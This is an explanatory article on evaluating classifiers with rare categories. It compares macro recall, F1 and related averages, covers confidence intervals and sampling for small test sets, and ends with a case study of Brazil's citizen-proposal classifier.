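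Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a real pair of systems much like A and B. Both check whether an AI model's responses break safety rules, and 83 of the 1,000 test responses did. One system found 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and the other found 47 with 69 false alarms. The more cautious second system had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), F1 (0.47 against 0.45) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68). The first had the higher macro recall, 0.81 against 0.75. ("Balanced accuracy" is another name for macro recall.)

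Collot and colleagues think the first system is better because they want to compare how often different models break the rules, and their argument applies to any office that uses labels for statistics. A classifier's count of urgent messages is the number of true ones it finds plus its false alarms. If the number of urgent messages rises from 10 to 20, A's count goes from 59 to 68 and B's from 2 to 4. A's total is far too high, but it rises by nine when the true number rises by ten, whereas B's rises by only two. In general, the change in the prevalence a classifier reports equals the change in true prevalence multiplied by the difference between its recall and its false-alarm rate. For two categories, macro recall ranks classifiers in the same order as this difference.

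Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three systems. In 75% of them, the system with the highest macro recall was the one that best ranked the models. The figure was 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But they drew recall and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated systems were worse than guessing. The percentages may not hold for classifiers anyone would seriously consider using.

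### What happens when a developer tunes for F1

A classifier that gives each message a probability needs a threshold, and developers often choose the one that maximizes F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) derived that threshold in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number of messages flagged and the number truly urgent. Suppose a system's F1 so far is F, and it flags one more message that has probability p of being urgent. The denominator grows by 1 whether or not the message is urgent. The numerator grows by 2 if it is urgent and by 0 if it isn't, which is 2p on average. Flagging the message therefore raises F1 on average exactly when 2p is greater than F, which means p is greater than F / 2.

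If messages are marked urgent in order from most to least probable, F1 keeps rising until the next message's probability is below half the F1 reached so far. The F1 at that point is the highest possible, so the best threshold is half the highest F1. This result assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the messages given a probability of 0.1 are urgent. Lipton and colleagues also prove a version for scores that aren't probabilities.

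The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. If the best F1 is 0.33, the threshold is about 0.17, and the system will accept up to five false alarms for each further urgent message it finds. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4 and the limit is 1.5 false alarms. A threshold set by weighing costs would depend only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but the F1 threshold rises as the classifier improves, so a doubtful message becomes less likely to be flagged.

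The same message can therefore get a different label depending on what else is in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a message with a probability of 0.1. If every other message has a lower probability, the system should flag it. If there are many other messages and each has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so the system should ignore it.

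Lipton and colleagues' other main result concerns an uninformative classifier that gives every message the same probability, the category's prevalence b. If it flags c of n messages, on average cb of the nb urgent messages will be among them, so its expected F1 is 2cb / (c + nb). This increases with c, so flagging every message maximizes it, however rare the category is, and gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b).

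For a category that makes up 0.1% of messages, flagging every message gives an F1 of 0.002. The F1 rises to 0.18 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.67 at 50%, and 0.97 at 95%. An F1 that shows real skill in a rare category can therefore show none in a common one. Lipton and colleagues conclude that macro-F1 gives extra weight to rare categories because they have more room to improve. For example, a classifier that flags everything in two categories, with prevalences of 50% and 10%, has a macro-F1 of 0.42. Perfecting the rare category would raise this to 0.83, but perfecting the common one would raise it only to 0.59. This extra weight helps rare categories when the classifier has something to learn from, but it can do damage when it doesn't.

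Lipton and colleagues saw such damage when they assigned subject terms to medical papers from a list of 26,853. To save computing time, they had compressed the text in a way that could erase very rare words, which made some rare terms unpredictable. They then set each term's threshold to maximise macro-F1. The best achievable F1 for the term "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002, and the system assigned it to more than a third of the test papers. When they set the thresholds to maximise micro-F1 instead, they saw nothing strange. A housing association that tuned for macro-F1 with too few harassment messages could end up with most of its post in the harassment queue.

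In practice, developers usually choose a threshold by trying many values on labelled data. Lipton and colleagues simulated this for a classifier whose scores carried no information, using a million labelled examples per run. For very rare categories, the threshold with the highest F1 on those examples often flagged almost nothing, because a few lucky hits among the top-scored examples gave a higher F1 than flagging everything.

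One classifier trained on the Michigan comments seems to have labelled everything positive. Ge and colleagues first trained classifiers to separate comments that ask the council to do something from the rest, such as announcements of community events. Logistic regression had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.948 (0.9477 to four places) and an F1 of 0.973. The test set was a sixth of the 913 labelled comments, which is 153 after rounding up. With perfect recall on 153 comments, that precision is possible only if the classifier labelled all of them as requests and was right about 145. It therefore had an F1 of 0.973 while recognising none of the eight comments that weren't requests.

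Unlike the classifier in Lipton and colleagues' proof, this one had learned something, because when Ge and colleagues applied it to eight other cities, it labelled between 64% and 97% of each city's comments as requests, rather than all of them. Requests also make up 88% of all the labelled comments, so labelling every comment a request gives high accuracy as well. The case does show that a high F1 for a common category can hide complete failure on a small one.

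It may also have affected which model they chose. For each individual concern, Ge and colleagues used the model that scored best, usually a neural network called RoBERTa. To identify requests, they used logistic regression because two neural networks had lower F1 scores, 0.776 for DistilBERT and 0.847 for RoBERTa. But the neural networks' scores can't be ordinary precision and recall on the same test. DistilBERT's recall was 0.75, or about 108 of the 145 requests. Even if it had also wrongly labelled all eight other comments as requests, its precision would have been 0.93, but the reported figure is 0.85. The neural networks' scores are most likely averages over both categories. Averaged the same way, logistic regression's F1 would be (0.973 + 0) / 2 = 0.49, the lowest of the three.

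### Why prevalence doesn't affect macro recall

Macro recall was the only score besides recall itself that stayed the same for both A and B when the number of urgent messages changed. Opitz explains why, as part of a comparison of common measures by five properties:

- Monotonicity: a correct answer never lowers the score, and an error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the score can depend on which category an answer concerns, and not just on whether it is right.
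- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per category.
- Prevalence invariance: if a category's share of the test messages changes but the classifier still files the same proportions of it in each place, the score doesn't change.
- Chance correction: no classifier that ignores the messages can score above a known limit, which depends only on the number of categories.

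| Measure | Monotonicity | Class sensitivity | Decomposability | Prevalence invariance | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Macro-F1 (plain average) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro-F1 (other formula) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Macro precision | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro recall | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
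| Cohen's kappa | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Macro-F1 gives each category's F1 the same weight in the average. Opitz points out that this is the only sense in which it "treats all categories equally", which is a common reason for choosing it. Each F1 still depends on the size of the other categories. If the housing association received ten times as many repairs messages and the classifier made the same proportion of errors on them, it would label 10 repairs messages as harassment instead of one. Precision for harassment would fall from 2/3 to 2/12 and its F1 from 0.50 to 0.24, even though the classifier would handle harassment messages exactly as before.

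Recall avoids this because it divides the harassment messages found by all the harassment messages. Both counts come from the same category, so recall stays at 0.40 when there are ten times as many of either kind of message, and an average of recalls stays the same too.

A classifier that ignores the text has an average recall of about one divided by the number of categories, however it divides its predictions among them. Suppose it puts 70% of messages in repairs, 20% in rent and 10% in harassment. Its recall on those categories is about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The shares always add up to 1, so the average is about 0.33. With 36 categories it is about 0.028.

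Opitz gives three ways of reading macro recall. First, it is the accuracy the classifier would have if every category had the same number of test messages. Second, it is the chance that the classifier correctly files a message drawn by picking a category at random and then a message from it. Third, it measures how much a gambler would win. Suppose the gambler bets one coin on the classifier's label for each of the housing association's 100 messages, and a bookmaker pays fair odds based on prevalence. A correct repairs label pays 1.25 coins and a correct harassment label pays 20. The classifier's 90 correct labels pay 215 coins in total, a profit of 115, whereas a classifier that ignored the messages would break even on average.

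Recall is also easier to carry over to new conditions. Multiplying recall by the expected prevalence and dividing by the share of messages the classifier flags gives an estimate of precision. For system A, that is 0.9 × 0.001 / 0.0059, or about 0.15. Precision from an old test can't be converted to recall in the same way. This assumes that the messages within each category stay the same in kind. If tenants start describing a new type of harassment in new words, recall will change.

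Macro recall hides the work that false alarms create. Suppose system A raised 2,000 false alarms instead of 50. Only one flag in 223 would be right, and staff might well stop reading them. Yet macro recall would be 0.85, far above B's 0.60. When 10 of 10,000 messages are urgent, finding one more of them raises macro recall as much as 999 extra false alarms lower it. That trade-off is hardly more realistic as a general rule than the F1 limit of five false alarms. Opitz suggests reporting accuracy and macro recall together. For systems like these, though, staff would learn more from the number of false alarms per day than from accuracy.

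### Averages that follow the worst category

Macro recall is an ordinary average, so it can hide one failed category, just as macro-F1 can. Yu, Du and Wu (2024), in *Reviving Undersampling for Long-Tailed Learning*, treat macro recall and three other averages as cases of one formula. The formula raises each category's recall to a power p, takes the ordinary average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, which is macro recall, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the worst categories.

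| Recalls | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Housing association: 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Nine categories at 0.80 and one at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The last two rows have the same macro recall, but one classifier finds 40% of the messages in its worst category and the other finds 1%.

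*No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) found that research on image classification had overlooked how an average can hide very low recall in individual categories. It compared five published methods for sorting pictures into 100 categories, where the largest category had 100 times as many training pictures as the smallest. The test set had the same number of pictures in each category, so accuracy equaled macro recall. Accuracy rose from 42% for the weakest method to 51% for the strongest, but recall for the worst category was between 2% and 5% for all five, with no clear trend. The harmonic mean of the categories' recalls also ranked some methods differently than macro recall did. For example, RIDE had a higher macro recall than MiSLAS (48.6% against 47.1%) but a much lower harmonic mean (23.9% against 30.9%).

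Researchers in long-tailed classification usually report separate averages for categories with many, some and few training examples. Du and Wu found that some categories with few examples did better than some with many, so the average for any of the three groups can still hide a category that the classifier handles badly.

The same thing can happen in text classification, even with three categories. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 contest that ranked 37 teams by their macro recall in labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%, for a macro recall of 68.1%. The fifth-place team had 70%, 64% and 67%, for a macro recall of 66.9%. It would have beaten that winner on the harmonic mean of the recalls, 66.8% to 65.0%, and it had the highest accuracy of the leading teams. Which system is better depends on how much it matters that the winner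 missed nearly half of one kind of tweet.

The stricter averages have weaknesses too. If any category has a recall of 0, the minimum, harmonic mean and geometric mean are all 0, so a classifier that fails on one category of 36 scores the same as one that fails on 20. Du and Wu evidently worked around this, since they report a harmonic mean of 2.05% for a method whose worst category had a recall of 0. The minimum also depends on a single category, which in long-tailed data may have only a handful of test messages, so chance can change it a lot. Like macro recall, all four averages use only recall and so don't account for false alarms.

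A developer can report more than one number. Opitz recommends giving the recall of each category when there are few categories, and the variance alongside the average when there are many. A reader could tell from the variance that some categories are doing much worse than others, but not which ones. For 36 categories, a table of support, precision and recall fits on one page.

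## How far can a score based on a handful of messages be trusted?

A table of per-category scores would show the housing association a recall of 0.40 for harassment, based on the five harassment messages in the test set. If the classifier had found one more of them, recall would have been 0.60, and if it had found two more, 0.80.

The association wants to know how the classifier will handle the harassment messages that tenants send next year. The five test messages are a small sample of what tenants might write, and a different five could have given a very different recall. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true recall, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

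For a share such as recall, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If the classifier finds x of n messages, the interval is

(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains the extra numbers as about four imaginary messages, two found and two missed, which pull the estimate towards one half. If a classifier finds two messages out of five, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77, and if it finds three, from 0.23 to 0.88. A classifier that finds none of the five could still have a true recall of 0.43.

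The simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n). For none out of five this gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the true share is certain to be zero. In Anglin's simulations of both methods, with fewer than 50 messages and a high true recall, the Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

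Five messages can still show that a classifier is failing badly on a category. If its true recall were 0.90, the chance of missing all five would be 1 in 100,000. But when many categories are compared, the worst score is likely to be partly bad luck. Suppose each of 36 categories has five test messages and a true recall of 0.60. The classifier has about a 1% chance (0.4^5) of missing all five in a given category, but about a 31% chance of doing so in at least one of the 36. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for making many comparisons, widens each interval. With 36 categories, it raises the upper limit on recall for none out of five from 0.43 to 0.67.

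On the 12 complaints about illegal fees in the Central Java test set, the older method had an F1 of 0.10 and the pretrained model had an F1 of zero. The older method would get 0.10 by assigning the category eight times and being right once, so the difference may come down to one complaint. The pretrained model found none of the 12, but its recall on a larger sample of such complaints could still be as high as 0.24.

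A rare category can still have enough test messages for a precise score. DWP's urgent messages were rare, but its test data would include about 10,700 of them. If the recall of 79.7% was measured on those messages, its confidence interval extends less than one percentage point either side.

### How many messages are enough?

Suppose the association wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the classifier misses fewer than 10% of harassment messages. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of no miss among n test messages would be 0.9^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 29, so the association needs 29 harassment messages and no miss. With one miss it needs 46. (These are one-sided calculations. The two-sided Wilson interval asks for 35 messages with no miss.)

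Even a good classifier would often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of missing none of the 29 messages. Measuring recall takes more messages than showing that it exceeds a minimum. Anglin calculates that a 95% interval of ±0.05 needs about 145 messages from the category if recall is 0.90, and 245 if it is 0.80.

If 0.1% of messages belong to a category, a random sample needs about 29,000 messages to include an average of 29 from that category. Reading them at a minute each would take about 480 hours, and roughly half of such samples would contain fewer than 29.

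All these figures assume that the messages are independent. If one tenant wrote all five harassment messages, the test measures how well the classifier handles that tenant's way of writing. Anglin adjusts for this by dividing the number of messages by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of messages per person and ρ measures how alike the results are within one person's messages. With ρ = 0.1, 30 messages at three per person count as 25 independent messages, and 300 messages at 30 per person count as about 77. Identical letters from a campaign have a ρ close to 1, so a hundred copies count as about one.

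In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) apply a stricter rule to medical recordings. When the goal is to estimate how well a system will do on new people, they count 600 segments of brain activity from 30 people as 30 cases.

### One message and the whole average

A category with a single test message has an F1 of 1 if the classifier files that message correctly and puts nothing else in the category, and 0 if it misfiles the message. With K categories, that one prediction can therefore move macro-F1 by up to 1/K (0.028 for 36 categories), plus a small change from the category that wrongly received the message.

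These jumps add up. Suppose 10 of the 36 categories have one test message each, and the classifier has a 50% chance of classifying each one correctly. Luck on those ten messages alone gives macro-F1 a standard deviation of 0.044.

Researchers often rank systems on smaller gaps than that. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (Yoon, Ruggles and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that sort paragraphs of US hydropower licences into 135 kinds of environmental obligation, such as building passages for fish. The training data came from licences issued from 2014 to 2016, and the test set was 5,860 paragraphs from 2017, of which 753 contained an obligation. One system was a classifier trained in the ordinary way (BERT). Another gave a language model the definitions of the categories most similar to the paragraph and asked which applied.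 A hybrid used BERT to find the relevant paragraphs and the language model to label them.

Macro-F1 was 0.129 for BERT, 0.141 for the language model and 0.160 for the hybrid. The scores are low partly because only 53 of the 135 categories appeared in the test. Yoon and colleagues counted the other 82 as zero, so no system could have scored above 53/135, or 0.39.

The language model's lead over BERT is 0.012, less than macro-F1 would rise if two categories went from an F1 of 0 to 1. The lead comes entirely from the eight tested categories with five or fewer training examples, where BERT scored zero. On the other 45, BERT scored higher, at about 0.38 against 0.36, calculated from the published group averages. The eight categories had so few examples in three years of licences that they probably had only a few in 2017 as well.

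Yoon and colleagues also report that on categories with no training examples, the hybrid scored 0.619 and the language model 0.556. Only two such categories appeared in the test, and a gap of that size can come from two false alarms. If one category has two correct labels and five errors, removing two false alarms raises its F1 from 0.44 to 0.57 and the average of the two categories by 0.063.

The language model almost certainly has an advantage here, because BERT could not learn categories it had never seen. The size of that advantage is less certain.

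Some researchers respond to the noise by relying on micro-F1. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) focuses on it because categories with very few examples can make macro-F1 unstable. But micro-F1 is steadier only because rare categories have little effect on it.

### Intervals for macro-F1

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) derived a formula for the uncertainty of macro-F1 in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*. They treat the confusion matrix as a random draw, calculate how much a small increase in each cell changes macro-F1, and combine those effects with the cells' natural variation. In their example, 7 of 100 cases belong to the rarest of three categories. Macro-F1 is 0.689, with a confidence interval from 0.562 to 0.817. The interval for micro-F1, 0.804 to 0.936, is about half as wide.

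The same formula gives the housing association's macro-F1 of 0.75 an interval from 0.59 to 0.90. About 85% of the variance comes from six of the 100 messages: the two harassment messages the classifier found, the three it missed, and the repairs message it labelled as harassment.

Even this wide interval is probably too narrow. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a test in which one category held 80% of the cases and two held 10% each. Their 95% interval for macro-F1 contained the true value 79% of the time with 25 cases, 91% with 100 and 94% with 500.

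They also applied the formula to a system that recognises sleep stages, and got an interval from 0.801 to 0.809. The test had 59,066 half-minute recordings from only 62 people, so by Baygin and colleagues' rule, the interval is much too narrow for judging how the system would do on a new person.

*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) calculates an interval for the F1 of a single category from F*, the number of true positives divided by the total number of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F* is a proportion, so the Wilson formula gives its interval. Converting both ends with F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*) gives the interval for F1. For harassment, F* is 2/6, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.70, so F1 is 0.50, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.82.

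The other common method is the bootstrap. The computer draws 100 messages at random from the 100 test messages, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score on this sample, repeats both steps at least a thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap works for any score, including macro-F1, without a special formula.

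Resampling the test set is unreliable for tiny categories, because it can't produce a message that wasn't in the test. If the classifier missed all five harassment messages, it misses them in every resample, and the interval for recall is 0 to 0. If a category has one test message, about 37% of the resamples leave it out, and the rest only repeat that message with the same result. In the resamples that leave it out, the category's F1 is often 0/0, so the interval for macro-F1 depends on how the software handles undefined scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same failure in comparisons between small groups of people, where resamples with empty cells produce undefined results or intervals that are too narrow.

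To remedy this, Anglin adds one imaginary message to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before resampling. For recall, this adds one found message and one missed message. If the classifier finds none of a category's five messages, the interval becomes 0 to 0.43, the same as Wilson's. In simulations with a category at 10% prevalence and 30 to 100 test messages, the ordinary bootstrap interval for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage, while the adjusted interval almost always had 95% coverage.

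Another option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about which values of recall are plausible and updates it with the counts. If every value is equally plausible at the start, finding none of five messages gives a range from about 0 to 0.46. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian method whenever any count in a comparison is below 30.

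The largest comparison of methods, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks and found the ordinary percentile bootstrap the most robust method overall. This need not contradict Anglin, because the comparison covered many scores and sample sizes, while Anglin's hardest cases had only three to ten messages in the category. With 25 images or fewer, André and colleagues also found the Wilson interval better for accuracy.

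They also found that intervals for accuracy became reliable (about 94% coverage) with about 50 images, but macro recall needed about three times as many. With 50 images, the interval for macro recall failed badly in 23 cases, 18 of which had imbalanced test data. None of their tasks had more than six categories, so a system with 36 would presumably need far more images.

Neither kind of interval covers errors in the reference labels. Retraining a model several times does not make up for a small test set either, because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, repeating runs or splits creates no new cases. Kumar's standard deviation of 0.029 across three random seeds, for example, measures how much training varies when the test articles stay the same.

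### Searching for rare messages

Almost none of the messages in a random sample would be harassment messages, so staff could look for them where they are likely to be. But they might find only the easy ones. For example, DWP's recall of 79.7% applies only to urgent messages that contained certain key words.

Reweighting can correct for an uneven search. If staff read one in 50 messages from a pile, each harassment message they find there counts as 50. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely from sample to sample.

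Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are about harassment. The classifier flags 100 messages, and staff read them all and find that 60 are correct. The other 40 harassment messages are among the 99,900 unflagged messages, and staff read a random sample of 1,500 unflagged messages. Each harassment message they find in that sample counts as about 67 in the estimate. Estimated recall is 100% if they find none, 47% if they find one, and 31% if they find two. True recall is 60%, and there is a 55% chance that they find none.

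Using the classifier's scores to choose which messages to read can improve the estimate. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed messages are among the 1,000 unflagged messages with the highest harassment scores. Staff read all 1,000 and a random 500 of the rest, for the same total of 1,500. About 95% of the time, they find no harassment among the 500 and estimate a recall of 67%. This is much closer to the true recall, but it still leaves out the ten missed messages with the lowest scores.

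Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, developed this idea for categories that make up 0.1% or less of a collection of images. Their method labels a few images, uses them to correct the classifier's scores, chooses the next batch with the corrected scores, and repeats. With as few as 100 labels, it could estimate F1 with a variance of 0.005, which means two standard deviations is about 0.14.

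They only draw from images with fairly high scores, accepting that this may undercount misses because it makes the estimate much steadier. This is sensible for comparing F1 scores. But an office worried about missed harassment messages would lose the evidence it most needs, since a message with an unusually low score may describe harassment in words the classifier never learned.

The gains also depend on how good the scores are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the data into groups, then favours likely errors within each group. For a system that reads handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 random ones. For a breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling, but with the groups, 50 labels were about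 as informative as 80 random ones. These figures are for estimating a system's overall error rate, so they don't carry over directly to recall in one category.

A search that doesn't involve the classifier avoids its blind spots. The association could look up the first messages from every tenant who later opened a harassment case. This measures recall only for people who pursued a case, but it can turn up messages that no list of keywords would catch.

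Two independent searches can also be used to estimate how many messages both missed. Suppose the case files lead to 20 harassment messages and a keyword search finds 15, of which 10 are in both sets. The keyword search found half of the case-file messages, so if its 15 are also about half of all harassment messages, the total is about 30, five more than the 25 that staff have seen. In practice, the most explicit messages probably turn up in both searches, which makes this estimate too low.

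### Making more of the messages already there

Pooling several years of messages takes little work if the old ones still have reliable labels. At five harassment messages a year, six years give 30. But tenants' language may have changed, and so may the category list, as the CFPB's did in 2017 and 2023. Any old messages used to train the classifier also can't be used to test it.

Cross-validation lets a developer use every message for both training and testing. The developer divides the messages into, say, five parts, trains five times with a different part left out each time, and tests each version on the part left out. If a category has only seven examples, though, its score is still based on seven messages. The spread between the five scores isn't a confidence interval either, because the five versions share most of their training data.

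Grouping related categories bases each score on more test messages, but it can hide a failing category, the problem per-category scores were meant to solve. Suppose seven categories about personal safety have five test messages each, and the classifier finds every message in six of them and none in the seventh. Recall for the group is 30 out of 35, or 0.86, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.94. This looks good even though the classifier missed one category completely, so the group score should appear alongside the seven separate counts.

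Comparing two classifiers can require reading far fewer messages than measuring either one. If both run on the same messages, staff only need to read those that one classifier labels as harassment and the other doesn't. On 30,000 messages there might be 60 of these. Reading them shows which classifier finds more harassment messages and which raises more false alarms, but not how many harassment messages both miss.

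Five messages are too few even to show that one classifier is better than another. If two classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the chance that all five favour the same one is 2 × 0.5^5, or 6.25%. It takes six disagreements, all favouring the same classifier, to get below the usual 5% threshold.

Even a large test set doesn't always show which classifier is better. *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining* (Yuan and Jiang, 2025) compared three classifiers on 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes, using a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. Two of them scored 0.248 and 0.274. Their confidence intervals, widened to allow for several comparisons at once, were 0.207 to 0.288 and 0.219 to 0.329, so the data don't settle which of the two is better.

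Finally, someone who knows the subject can read every rare message. Central Java has 79 complaints about illegal fees, which an expert could probably read in a day. Reading them doesn't enlarge the sample, but it can explain the errors. If all three of the association's missed harassment messages opened with a request for a repair, that would be a useful finding about the classifier, whatever its true miss rate.

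If the association read all of last year's messages, rather than a sample, and those five were the only harassment messages, then the classifier missed three of the five, and that figure needs no interval. The association would need an interval to predict next year from it.

### What to report when there is no estimate

The association could publish its results like this, with the empty noise category that it added to its list:

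| Category | Found / test messages | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 76 / 80 | 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Rent | 12 / 15 | 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.93 |
| Harassment | 2 / 5 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| Noise | 0 / 0 | not estimated | none |

The counts matter more than the decimals, because a reader who sees "2 / 5" is unlikely to treat 0.40 as a stable property of the classifier. Reporting a recall of 0 for noise would suggest that the classifier had failed, and leaving out the row would suggest that nothing was missing. If the association also quotes macro-F1, it should say how many categories went into the average and how it treated noise.

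The table needs a note on how staff found the test messages, over what period and from how many people. The note can also include the time needed to gather better evidence. At five harassment messages a year, the association will need almost six years to collect 29.

A category may still occur even if the test sample contains no messages from it. When a random sample of n messages contains none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the category's prevalence is about 3/n. For a sample of 1,500, that is 0.2%, or up to 200 messages in every 100,000.

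## What happened when Brazil sorted citizens' proposals by subject?

Brazil's federal government launched Brasil Participativo, its national participation platform, in 2023 to consult the public on its plan for 2024 to 2027. Each participant could submit up to three proposals and vote for three. According to the government's report, *Relatório da Participação Social no PPA 2024-2027*, officials sent ministries the 50 proposals with the most votes overall and the 20 with the most votes for each of 37 ministries. That is at most 790 of the 8,254 proposals submitted, or less than 10%.

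According to Ferreira and Rocha, staff still tend to assess only the most popular proposals. The platform's developers hoped a classifier would let managers find and summarise the rest by subject.

Jardim (2024), in *O PPA Federal 2024-2027*, found that women cast more than their share of the votes but men submitted more of the proposals. Most participants were aged 25 to 44, but people aged 45 to 65 wrote the most proposals. A classifier trained on these texts therefore learns mainly from older writers.

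### An official list of subjects

The developers began with software that groups similar texts without a fixed list of categories. Its best configuration produced 56 groups. A software engineer on the project said that themes produced this way could impose "a very large cognitive load" on managers, and the team moved to a fixed list. Ferreira and colleagues describe how hard it was to agree on the list. A draft passed between several teams, and the government side rejected it when it seemed nearly finished.

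The team adapted an existing vocabulary that federal agencies use to index documents and websites. A former government director of the project called it only "the best parameterized one available at that moment". Ministério do Planejamento's *Vocabulário Controlado de Governo Eletrônico* (2016) lists 26 main subjects, such as housing, energy and sanitation, and is meant for people with no training in indexing. The team added missing policy subjects, and the adapted list has 36 categories.

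Some of the official category boundaries would surprise a newcomer. Proposals about city buses belong under urban planning, because the transport category is mainly for national and international transport. Civil defence appears under both national defence and public security. "Citizenship" is under social protection, a location described in a note as "not ideal".

The team had no expert labels to train on, so it used Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google that it could run on its own computer. According to *Semantic Clustering of Civic Proposals* (Ferreira, da Silva and colleagues, 2025), the model received the category names and up to 1,500 characters of the proposal, and had to answer with one exact term. The instructions didn't explain where each category ends, so the model had no instruction to file city buses under urban planning.

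Gemma labelled 8,150 training proposals and 2,036 test proposals in about 95 minutes, roughly half a second each. The proposals came from consultations on the four-year plan and on climate policy, and from a youth congress.

The three largest categories hold 42% of the training examples, and the three smallest have 23 examples in total. If the test data have the same proportions, the three smallest categories have about six test proposals in total.

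The developers considered merging rare categories to shorten the tail, but kept the list intact because analysts and political scientists on the project valued the detail. Merging also raises scores without improving the classifier. If the classifier often confuses two categories, combining them counts those errors as correct answers, even though a manager can no longer tell the two subjects apart. Ferreira and colleagues report that reorganising the categories improved the scores, but found no confirmation that the new categories were more useful to the people who work with them.

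### Four set-ups

Each set-up began by turning a proposal into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, usually with a language model trained on Portuguese. A simpler classifier then used the numbers to choose a category. Ferreira and Rocha compared four versions:

- **No correction.** Logistic regression trained on the data as they were.
- **Synthetic examples.** Gemma wrote additional proposals, and a filter removed those too similar to existing ones. This raised the number of training texts from 7,872 to 11,530.
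- **SMOTE** (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). This creates new examples as numbers, without writing any text. It picks an example from a rare category, finds a similar one in the same category, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them.
- **Two routed classifiers.** One covered the 11 largest categories and the other covered 24 smaller ones, with the boundary at 200 training examples. A proposal went to the large-category classifier first, and passed to the other only if the first wasn't confident enough.

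The developers tested each version offline, then sent 2,000 test proposals through a service that imitated real use. They did this ten times and averaged the results.

| Set-up | Offline accuracy | Offline macro-F1 | Simulated use: accuracy | Simulated use: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.667 | 0.506 |
| No correction | 0.678 | 0.515 | 0.661 | 0.492 |
| SMOTE | 0.617 | 0.465 | 0.608 | 0.407 |
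| Routed: 11 large categories | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.534 (pair) | 0.398 (pair) |
| Routed: 24 small categories | 0.754 | 0.639 | | |

The classifiers cover 35 categories, not 36, so one category dropped out before this stage.

SMOTE did much worse than no correction, but the comparison isn't fair because the SMOTE version used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, while the others used logistic regression. The loss of 0.085 in macro-F1 could come from SMOTE, XGBoost or both. Running SMOTE with logistic regression, or XGBoost without SMOTE, would have separated the two effects.

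SMOTE may do little for the smallest categories. It creates each new point on a line between two existing examples, and the smallest category has only seven proposals, which make at most 21 pairs. None of the new points would represent a way of describing the subject that is far from those seven proposals.

The team had also chosen its methods by accuracy, in earlier experiments that compared logistic regression, XGBoost and two others. Accuracy gives almost no weight to the three smallest categories, which hold 0.3% of the training data. Ferreira and Rocha themselves recommend judging the system by macro-F1, which they call a fairness-oriented metric, and by the F1 of each category.

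### Why the routed design had looked best

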